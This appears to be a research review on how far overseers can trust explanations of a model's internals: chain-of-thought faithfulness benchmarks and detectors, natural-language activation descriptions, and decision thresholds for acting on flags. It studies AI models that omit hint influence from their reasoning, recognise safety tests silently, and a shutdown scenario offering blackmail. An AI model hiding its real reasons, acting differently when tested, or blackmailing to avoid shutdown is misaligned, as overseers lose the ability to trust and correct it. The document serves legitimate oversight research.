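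Šekrst and Geld point out that Claude might respond to the added vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They think the experiment links the state to the choice of number but doesn't establish that the state is a belief. For an overseer who wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer, that link matters more than whether the state counts as a belief. A failed edit is harder to interpret because the claim may be false, the rebuilt activation may be inaccurate, or the relevant information may be at another layer or position.

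## Judging whether one chain of thought is faithful

A chain of thought is the target model's own account of its thinking, whereas an NLA's account comes from a second model. But the chain can leave out things that changed the answer, as Claude's did with the reward for even numbers. Experiments usually measure how often such omissions happen, but an overseer with a single chain needs to know whether that chain has one.

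### Why a model's record doesn't settle a single case

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a user suggesting an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

Suppose hints change 10 of every 100 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in four of those 10 cases. Of the 96 chains that mention no hint, six omit one that changed the answer, so the risk of an omission is 6%. If hints changed 50 answers and the acknowledgement rate were still 40%, 30 of the 80 chains that mention no hint would omit one that changed the answer, and the risk would be 38%. The acknowledgement rate also doesn't show which chains have these omissions.

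Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful, even when the hint changed the answer. For instance, a user's suggestion might lead a model to check an option it had overlooked, and the written check could then be the real reason for the answer.

### FaithCoT-Bench

Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench (October 2025) to test detectors on one reasoning trace at a time. The benchmark contains over 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, facts, algebra and biomedicine. Annotators labelled more than 300 of them unfaithful. About 42% of these looked like post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes reasoning to justify it. Nearly all the rest had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant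 steps.

The instructions told annotators to accept a trace that honestly shows a mistaken line of thought, so correctness and faithfulness can come apart:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Almost a quarter of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and almost half of the wrong ones came with faithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods, two of them simple baselines. Five change the reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes, on the theory that faithful reasoning should affect the answer. Two use the model's output probabilities. Answer tracing, for example, checks whether the final answer becomes more probable as the reasoning proceeds. The last two ask another language model to judge the reasoning, step by step or as a whole.

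The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama's traces. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags).

| Method | Logic | Facts | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Perplexity (how fluent the text is) | 19.2 | 40.5 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
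| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 52.6 | 59.3 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | 50.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Forcing an early answer | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| Answer tracing | 45.9 | 50.5 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| Information gain | 51.2 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Judge, step by step | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
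| Judge, whole trace | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

On the benchmark's overall counts, a detector that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 49.5, and one that flagged every wrong answer would have 52.2. Many of the scores in the table are no better than these, and only the two judges score above both in every subject. The comparison is rough because the share of unfaithful traces differs between models and subjects.

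The whole-trace judge did worse on the stronger models. On algebra, its F1 was 73.3 for Qwen, 54.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 41.6 for Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning. Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when unfaithful traces are rare. Random guessing had an F1 of 40.7 for Qwen, 10.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.6 for Gemini. But kappa, which allows for chance agreement, also fell, from 66.5 for Qwen to 46.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 44.7 for Gemini.

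### Wrong answers and deleted steps

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) re-analyses the benchmark's released labels, which differ from the published counts. In the release, 69% of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the published counts. Until July 2026, the documentation also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have confused the two groups.

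Angdembay and colleagues could predict which chains of thought were labeled unfaithful with an AUROC of 0.70 just from whether the answer was wrong. None of the cheaper automatic scores they tried did better. A GPT-4o-mini judge without access to the correct answers reached 0.78. Its AUROC was 0.83 among correct answers but only 0.68 among wrong ones, so it is least useful when an overseer is investigating a mistake.

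One popular score pointed the wrong way. It deletes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

(1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning, but its AUROC for that was 0.35. The score averaged 0.23 for faithful traces with correct answers and 0.41 for unfaithful traces with correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work around a missing step, while a justification built for a fixed answer falls apart without it. An overseer who trusted answers that depend heavily on the written steps would then be trusting the wrong traces.

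### Labels that rest on the text

The main objection to the benchmark is that its labels rest on visible signs in the text. Shen and colleagues' published evaluation prompt for language models defines unfaithfulness much as the annotators' instructions do. A model judge can therefore agree with the annotators by applying the same rules to the same text, and both would miss unfaithful reasoning that shows none of those signs.

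Some labels are also debatable. In one trace, the model reasoned that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and so never stood for "cessation of motor activity". The annotators marked this unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But a Greek origin is a good reason to reject the idea that "coma" is an abbreviation, and we can't tell from the text whether the model relied on that reason.

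Angdembay and colleagues produced a trace that such labels would miss. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra problem. When the user suggested B, the correct answer, the model wrote a tidy derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion.

Even this experiment doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer in a particular trace. The researchers took the problems that the model had got wrong without a hint but right with one, and sampled it again without hints. It solved 59% of them, so the hint may have made no difference in many of the original hinted traces. An overseer who suspects a particular influence can run the question many times with and without it, but this measures how often the influence changes the answer, not whether it did so in the trace being judged.

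The labels still have some value, and a flag that points to a real gap is more useful than a clean result. A trace that skips an essential step is an incomplete account of how the model could have reached the answer, whatever happened inside the model.

The labels also seem to match a difference in at least one model's activations. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's activations, without human labels, to distinguish ordinary traces from those where the model was given a hint and didn't mention it. When applied to benchmark traces with wrong answers, the probe separated unfaithful errors from honest ones with an average AUROC of 0.62 across layers, which was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). A probe given only the questions and a classifier given only the text both failed to transfer, so neither question difficulty nor obvious features of the wording are likely to explain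 the result. However, the effect is small, and the same test failed on Qwen.

Other researchers avoid human labels by intervening on the model. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measure the effect on its prediction. A large effect is evidence that the model relies on that information, regardless of how the trace reads.

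### Asking the model how confident it is

An overseer could also ask the target model how far to trust its own explanation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this with models up to GPT-4, on three sets of arithmetic problems and two of commonsense questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied little. Like the numbers that activation oracles write, these scores were almost useless for choosing between explanations.

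They had more success with consistency. They asked each question in ten paraphrased forms, and separately sampled five explanations at a temperature of 1.0. They compared two chains of thought by having a language model check which steps in each had an equivalent in the other, then dividing the number of matched steps by the total number of steps in both. For example, if one chain has three steps, all matched, and the other has four steps, two of them matched, the agreement is 5/7, or 0.71. The confidence score is the average agreement between the original chain and the new ones.

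Tanneru and colleagues found that more consistent explanations tended to be more faithful, but for chains of thought they measured faithfulness only for whole datasets, and the relationship held for four of the five. This is weak evidence about any single explanation. Their measure also assumed that reasoning is post hoc if the model gives the same answer after seeing only part of it. The results for deleted steps cast doubt on that assumption, since a model may reach the same answer early just because the problem is easy.

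Consistency is also weak evidence of faithfulness when something outside the reasoning drives the answer. For example, if a user's suggestion remains in the prompt, the model could write much the same justification for it every time.

### Comparing the text with traced circuits

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector that looks for a mismatch between the written steps and the computation behind them. The team overlaps with the benchmark's. CIE-Scorer uses attribution graphs, which take a lot of compute for long texts, so it first chooses a few tokens in each sentence.

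1. It discards tokens that the model was nearly certain to write. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. The tokens with the largest effects, adjusted for the model's uncertainty, go forward.
2. It traces an attribution graph for each sentence from those tokens, and a neural network condenses the graph into a vector. This is the internal summary of the sentence.
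3. It averages the model's activations at layer 15 over the sentence and converts the result to the same format. This is the external summary.
4. It builds one graph of the whole trace from the internal summaries and another from the external ones. Each links every sentence to the next, and also to later sentences with similar summaries.
5. It finds the matching between the two graphs with the lowest total mismatch. That total is the unfaithfulness score.

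The mismatch is α times the average squared difference between links plus (1 − α) times the average squared difference between summaries. Suppose α is ½ and a trace has two sentences, with external summaries of 0 and 1 and internal summaries of 1 and 0. Matching the sentences in order preserves the link between them but makes both summaries differ by 1, so the mismatch is 0.5. Matching them crosswise makes the summaries agree but reverses the link, giving a mismatch of 0.25, which the detector uses because it is the lower of the two.

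CIE-Scorer learns from FaithCoT-Bench's human labels. Training pushes the score towards zero for traces labelled faithful and above a set margin for the others. On Llama's traces, its accuracy was 69% to 78%, depending on the subject. The paper reports the best results of any method it compared, but it leaves out the benchmark's own whole-trace judge. These are the F1 scores for both:

| Subject | CIE-Scorer | Judge, whole trace |
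|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Facts | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Algebra | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine | 79.7 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer averages 71.2, and the judge, which needs no access to the model's internals, averages 73.6. The two averages may not cover exactly the same traces, since CIE-Scorer needs some of them for training, but they give no clear reason to prefer the circuits.

The circuits do help. Removing the network that condenses the attribution graphs lowered the average F1 by about 10 points, and choosing tokens by uncertainty alone lowered it by about 13. CIE-Scorer also traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than an earlier circuit method, which ran out of memory on the logic and biomedical questions. Transfer to new subjects was uneven. A version trained on biomedical questions did as well on logic as one trained on logic, but most transfers involving algebra kept less than half of the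 F1 score.

The objection about labels also applies to this design. If a model wrote a convincing trace that left out the real reason for its answer, the annotators would probably label it faithful, and CIE-Scorer would then learn to give such traces a low score. The "external" summary also comes from the model's activations rather than from the words alone, so the method compares two views of the model's internals. Traces like the hinted derivation of B would make a fairer test, but Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer only on FaithCoT-Bench.

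Another detector suggests that a model's internals may matter little to success on this benchmark. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) feed each trace through a model and estimate which words its activations favour at each layer as the reasoning proceeds. A simple classifier then predicts the human label. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, was 0.62 to 0.77.

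Wang and colleagues ran the detector on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote some of the traces, and from Qwen3-4B, which wrote none. The detector did better with Qwen3-4B's activations in three of the four subjects. Those activations can't contain a record of how a different model reached its answer, so the detector must have been using information in the questions and the written reasoning.

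## What an overseer needs before acting on one explanation

An overseer often has to act before anyone can establish whether an explanation is right. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose an explanation suggests that a model deceived its user. If the overseer acts and nothing was wrong, the cost is 1 unit. If the overseer does nothing and the deception was real, the cost is 9. When the problem is real with probability p, acting has an expected cost of 1 − p and doing nothing has an expected cost of 9p. Acting is cheaper when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means p > 10%. In general, the threshold is

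cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed problem).

Equal costs give 50%, and swapping the 1 and the 9 gives 90%. The same explanation can therefore justify one action and not another.

The formula requires the probability that the problem is real, which few reliability scores provide. Torrielli and colleagues point out that auditors decide whether to flag or release a model by comparing a score with a threshold, so a miscalibrated score puts the threshold in the wrong place. If a score is 15% when the true probability is 2%, the overseer will act at an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 0.18 for doing nothing.

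Even a well-calibrated score may indicate only whether an explanation is faithful, not whether the overseer should act on it. For example, an explainer might correctly report that a model was representing deception, but there would be no problem to act on if the model was doing so because the user had asked for a story about a con artist.

### Rare problems and repeated false alarms

Suppose 2% of transcripts contain a problem, and an explainer flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The overseer can then run a second check with the same two rates on the flagged transcripts. The table shows the results for 10,000 transcripts in two cases: the second check's mistakes are independent of the explainer's, or it repeats half of the explainer's false alarms.

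| Transcripts | Problem present | No problem | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Explainer flags | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Independent check agrees | 128 | 24.5 | 84% |
| Independent check disagrees | 32 | 465.5 | 6% |
| Overlapping check agrees | 128 | 245 | 34% |
| Overlapping check disagrees | 32 | 245 | 12% |

Three-quarters of the explainer's flags are false alarms, because harmless transcripts are much more common. A flag multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.80/0.05 = 16. Agreement from the independent check multiplies them by 16 again, but agreement from the overlapping check multiplies them by only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6.

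With a threshold of 10%, the overseer should act on the first flag unless a further check lowers the probability below 10%. The independent check can do that, because the probability falls to 6% if it disagrees. The overlapping check can't change the decision, because the probability stays above 10% whether it agrees or not. Running it would waste effort, even though it is as accurate as the independent check when tested alone.

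Two descriptions from the same NLA at neighbouring positions are likely to share errors in this way. An activation oracle and an NLA may also share errors if they read the same activation, and both could wrongly flag the con artist story as real deception. An overseer can measure the overlap by running both checks on transcripts known to be harmless. If each check raises a false alarm on 5% of them and the errors are independent, both should raise an alarm on about 0.25%. If half of one check's false alarms recur in the other, the figure is 2.5%.

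### Searching until something turns up

These calculations assume that the overseer reads one explanation per transcript. An overseer who reads 50 explanations of a transcript, each with an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

Picking the highest score out of many also makes that score misleadingly high. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers, each with a 50% chance of recurring in any one sample. If the overseer takes 20 samples per question, the highest agreement will be at least 75% nearly nine times in ten. In a fresh set of samples, agreement for that answer would probably be around 50%.

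Choosing among methods has the same effect. Donnelly and colleagues compared an activation oracle with the same base model without oracle training. The base model had a median AUROC of 0.36 with the readout (the combination of layer and question format) that worked best for the oracle. The 0.58 mentioned earlier came from choosing the best of 18 readouts for the base model instead.

Anyone who reports one striking explanation should state how many explanations they searched and how they chose that one. The overseer can then repeat the check with new samples, and run the whole search on harmless transcripts to see how often it produces an equally striking explanation.

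### Language switching in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the word "vodka" in the prompt had cued Claude to answer in Russian by replacing it with "champagne". Claude still answered in Russian, which fitted the descriptions, since they had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five transcripts, each ending in a different language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before Claude used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

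Because the references appeared early and persisted, the researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found data like this.

Finding training data that matches the explanation is the strongest evidence, because those examples exist whether or not the NLA confabulates. The vodka edit is weaker evidence. It shows that the word wasn't necessary for the Russian reply, but it doesn't rule out many other causes. Finding the data doesn't prove that those examples caused the behaviour either, which would require retraining the model without them. But the developer doesn't need that proof before acting, because mismatched training data is worth correcting anyway.

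A more serious accusation needs more care. In the audit case with the rigged code tool, some NLA descriptions referred to deception. An overseer who read only those might have concluded that Claude had planned to mislead the user. But the references appeared only where Claude gave the answer that conflicted with the tool, not earlier, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned a deception. The attribution graph described earlier also pointed to a simpler cause than deception. The lack of earlier references is not conclusive by itself, since an NLA can leave things out.

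### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

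In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In a transcript where Claude chose not to blackmail and never mentioned a test, an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can look up what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. They used three manipulations:

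- They compared tests with real use. According to Anthropic, the NLA showed signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai transcripts.
- They added a vector to Claude's activations that represented being tested, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, adding it increased the measured awareness and subtracting it reduced the awareness.
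- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. As mentioned earlier, this never increased the measured awareness, but several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the weakest of these as evidence about a natural case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted information about testing into the activations, and the NLA's output mentioned it. This shows that the NLA can detect such information, but not that its mentions of testing are usually right when nothing has been inserted. The comparison with real use is closer to the overseer's question, but Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial wording and format applies to it too.

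Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their measure as relative, not calibrated. It counts a transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen positions in Claude's response refers to a test, a rule they call arbitrary. If such descriptions occurred at 1% of positions, a sample of 50 positions would include at least one 39% of the time, and a sample of 200 would do so 87% of the time, with no change in Claude. A figure of 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude was 26% confident it was being tested, or that it suspected a test on exactly 26% of problems.

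The rule can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Claude mentioned the test in its own text. Claude's responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random positions usually missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of positions right next to an explicit mention didn't refer to a test.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise level, but with only 50 transcripts, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A result of 16% or 26% is probably above the noise, while 8% could easily be within it.

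An overseer can use this measure to compare two versions of a test, but not to compare a single reading with a 10% threshold. For that, the overseer would need to know whether the model recognised the test in each transcript. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to provide such labels. Besides activation oracles, they tried simple classifiers and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into likely words. The classifiers reached a median AUROC of at most 0.66, and the Jacobian Lens reached 0.72. They chose the best versions after seeing the results, so these figures are probably a little optimistic. They did not test NLAs.

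### What an explanation adds to the transcript

The overseer usually has the transcript too, so an explanation is useful only if it improves on what a careful reading would reveal. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the three kinds of explainer that read activations do so.

The CHIVE pipeline looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

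The researchers then gave a stronger model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The model either worked from the transcript alone or could also make up to five calls to an explainer. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B.

| Evidence available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
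|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No explainer improved the predictions of any model, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with different numbers of calls, and after another model spent a night optimising the instructions.

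The explanations usually mentioned both the feature being edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's explanation included the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one clue supporting the link in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and in 30% of cases where it didn't. Such a clue multiplies the odds that the edit mattered by about 1.6, the same as agreement from the overlapping check described earlier. Most of the clues also repeated what the transcript already showed, so adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

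Some explanations did help. Gemma wrongly described an artefact in decompiled code as a trick to stop the compiler optimising it. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that idea and never mentioned decompiling, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because it had copied a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

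CHIVE covers only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, and anyone who can run the model could try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore present the result mainly as a warning about harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. They also barred the predictor from intervening on the model, so the result isn't evidence against methods such as steering.

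Explainers have done better on models with implanted secrets. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and gave it to an auditor. Without seeing the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. Narrow training may leave an unusually strong trace, whereas Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

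How much an explanation adds also depends on who is reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, historical period or native language. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

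An explanation might still be useful as a source of ideas to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by giving older Claude models a summary of each of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated. The models listed the cause the NLA had suggested among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For language switching, Opus 4.1 listed faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the summaries, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, good hypotheses seem easy to generate, and the hard part is finding out which one is right.

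### How people respond to uncertainty

An overseer given a reliability score may still use it badly. In an early experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021, *Show or Suppress?*) asked people to accept or reject wines using an AI system's quality score and an attribution of that score to five chemical measurements. Some measurements were uncertain, which made their attributions uncertain too. One version displayed that uncertainty, while another reduced the attributions of uncertain measurements and gave more weight to the others.

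Among the 131 participants in the analysis, displaying the uncertainty increased the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. Participants made an average of 12.0 correct decisions out of 15 when they saw the uncertainty and 12.6 when they saw an ordinary attribution, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the uncertain attributions raised the average to 13.9 and increased trust and confidence. However, the system was right about every wine, so trusting it more could only improve decisions. The experiment can't show whether suppression would make people trust a system that was wrong.

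Interviews revealed one way an error bar can backfire. The system gave vinegar taint an attribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. One participant thought the attribution should be positive, so she took the error bar as justification for treating it as positive and raised her estimate of the wine's quality.

More recent studies have found that people misread uncertainty displays. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring how features interact, reports that one participant with machine-learning experience at first mistook the explanation's uncertainty for uncertainty in the model's prediction. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed nurses and shift planners a forecast with a band around it. When asked for the most uncertain days, they tended to pick days when the band peaked rather than days when it was widest. A short note explaining the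 band didn't fix this, and participants also struggled to decide what to do with the information.

Understanding the score may not be enough either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores alongside a model's classifications of blood cells and still agreed with its wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The scores partly explain this, because the researchers deliberately included wrong classifications with low uncertainty.

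Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often but didn't significantly change their accuracy.

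The evidence is mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but found no evidence that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations of the AI's uncertainty had no effect on confidence, which averaged 5.78 out of 7 both with them and with no explanation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people whose explanations gave a range of values instead of a single value relied on the AI more than people who got no explanation, so a range doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

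Evidence that people can check looks more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) added citations to a chatbot's claims about data so that readers could see the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. Participants tended to rate false claims as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation, and to rate true claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation.

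Most of these studies are about uncertainty in a prediction or a measurement, not the chance that an explanation is unfaithful, so they are indirect evidence about AI oversight. Still, they suggest that a sentence such as "about 25 of every 100 flags like this one are real", together with the result of a check the overseer can repeat, would help an overseer more than an unexplained score or error bar.

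### Investigating, delaying a release and judging a person

A single unreliable explanation can justify a closer look. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability of a problem multiplied by the loss it would prevent exceeds its cost, which is the same whether or not it finds a problem. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full CHIVE investigation at $1 to $2 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the target model. At $2 each, investigating all 650 flags in the earlier example would cost $1,300, or about $8 for each of the 160 real problems among them. If people investigate instead, their time will probably cost more than the model fees, so it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring flags.

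The overseer should also investigate a random sample of the transcripts that the explainer didn't flag. In the example, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged transcripts contain the problem, and sampling is the only way to learn what kinds of problem the explainer misses.

A decision to delay a release concerns the whole model, so it can rest on many weak flags even when most of them are wrong. If none of the 10,000 transcripts had the problem, an explainer with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500, give or take 22. A count of 650 would be strong evidence that the problem exists, although only about a quarter of the flags would be real. But this depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 6.5%, harmless transcripts alone would produce about 650 flags.

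A short delay does less harm than releasing a dangerous model and is easier to reverse, so evidence like this could justify one while the developer runs further tests. A long delay or expensive retraining needs more evidence. The developer should be able to reproduce the behaviour, show that changing the suspected cause changes how often it occurs, and confirm this with evidence that doesn't depend on the original explainer. The discovery of the mismatched training data met the last condition.

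Decisions about a person need a higher threshold when a mistake would seriously harm them. If wrongly accusing someone of misuse is nine times as bad as missing a real case, the threshold is a 90% probability. In the earlier example, two independent checks raise the probability to only 84%, but a third would raise it to 99%. The figures must also hold for people like the one being judged, and a guarantee about average coverage doesn't ensure that.

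When a lender refuses a loan, the overseer needs to know whether the stated reasons are true. The lender should choose the comparison group before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several groups and report whichever reason is most convenient. If it also advises the applicant on what to change, it should first run the model on the record with those changes.

Another danger is that an explanation of a language model may describe what the model has inferred about its user, which can be wrong. In the language-switching case, the NLA's explanation that Claude took the user for a native Russian speaker seems to have been accurate. But Claude had based that guess on misleading cues, so the explanation was no evidence of the user's actual first language.
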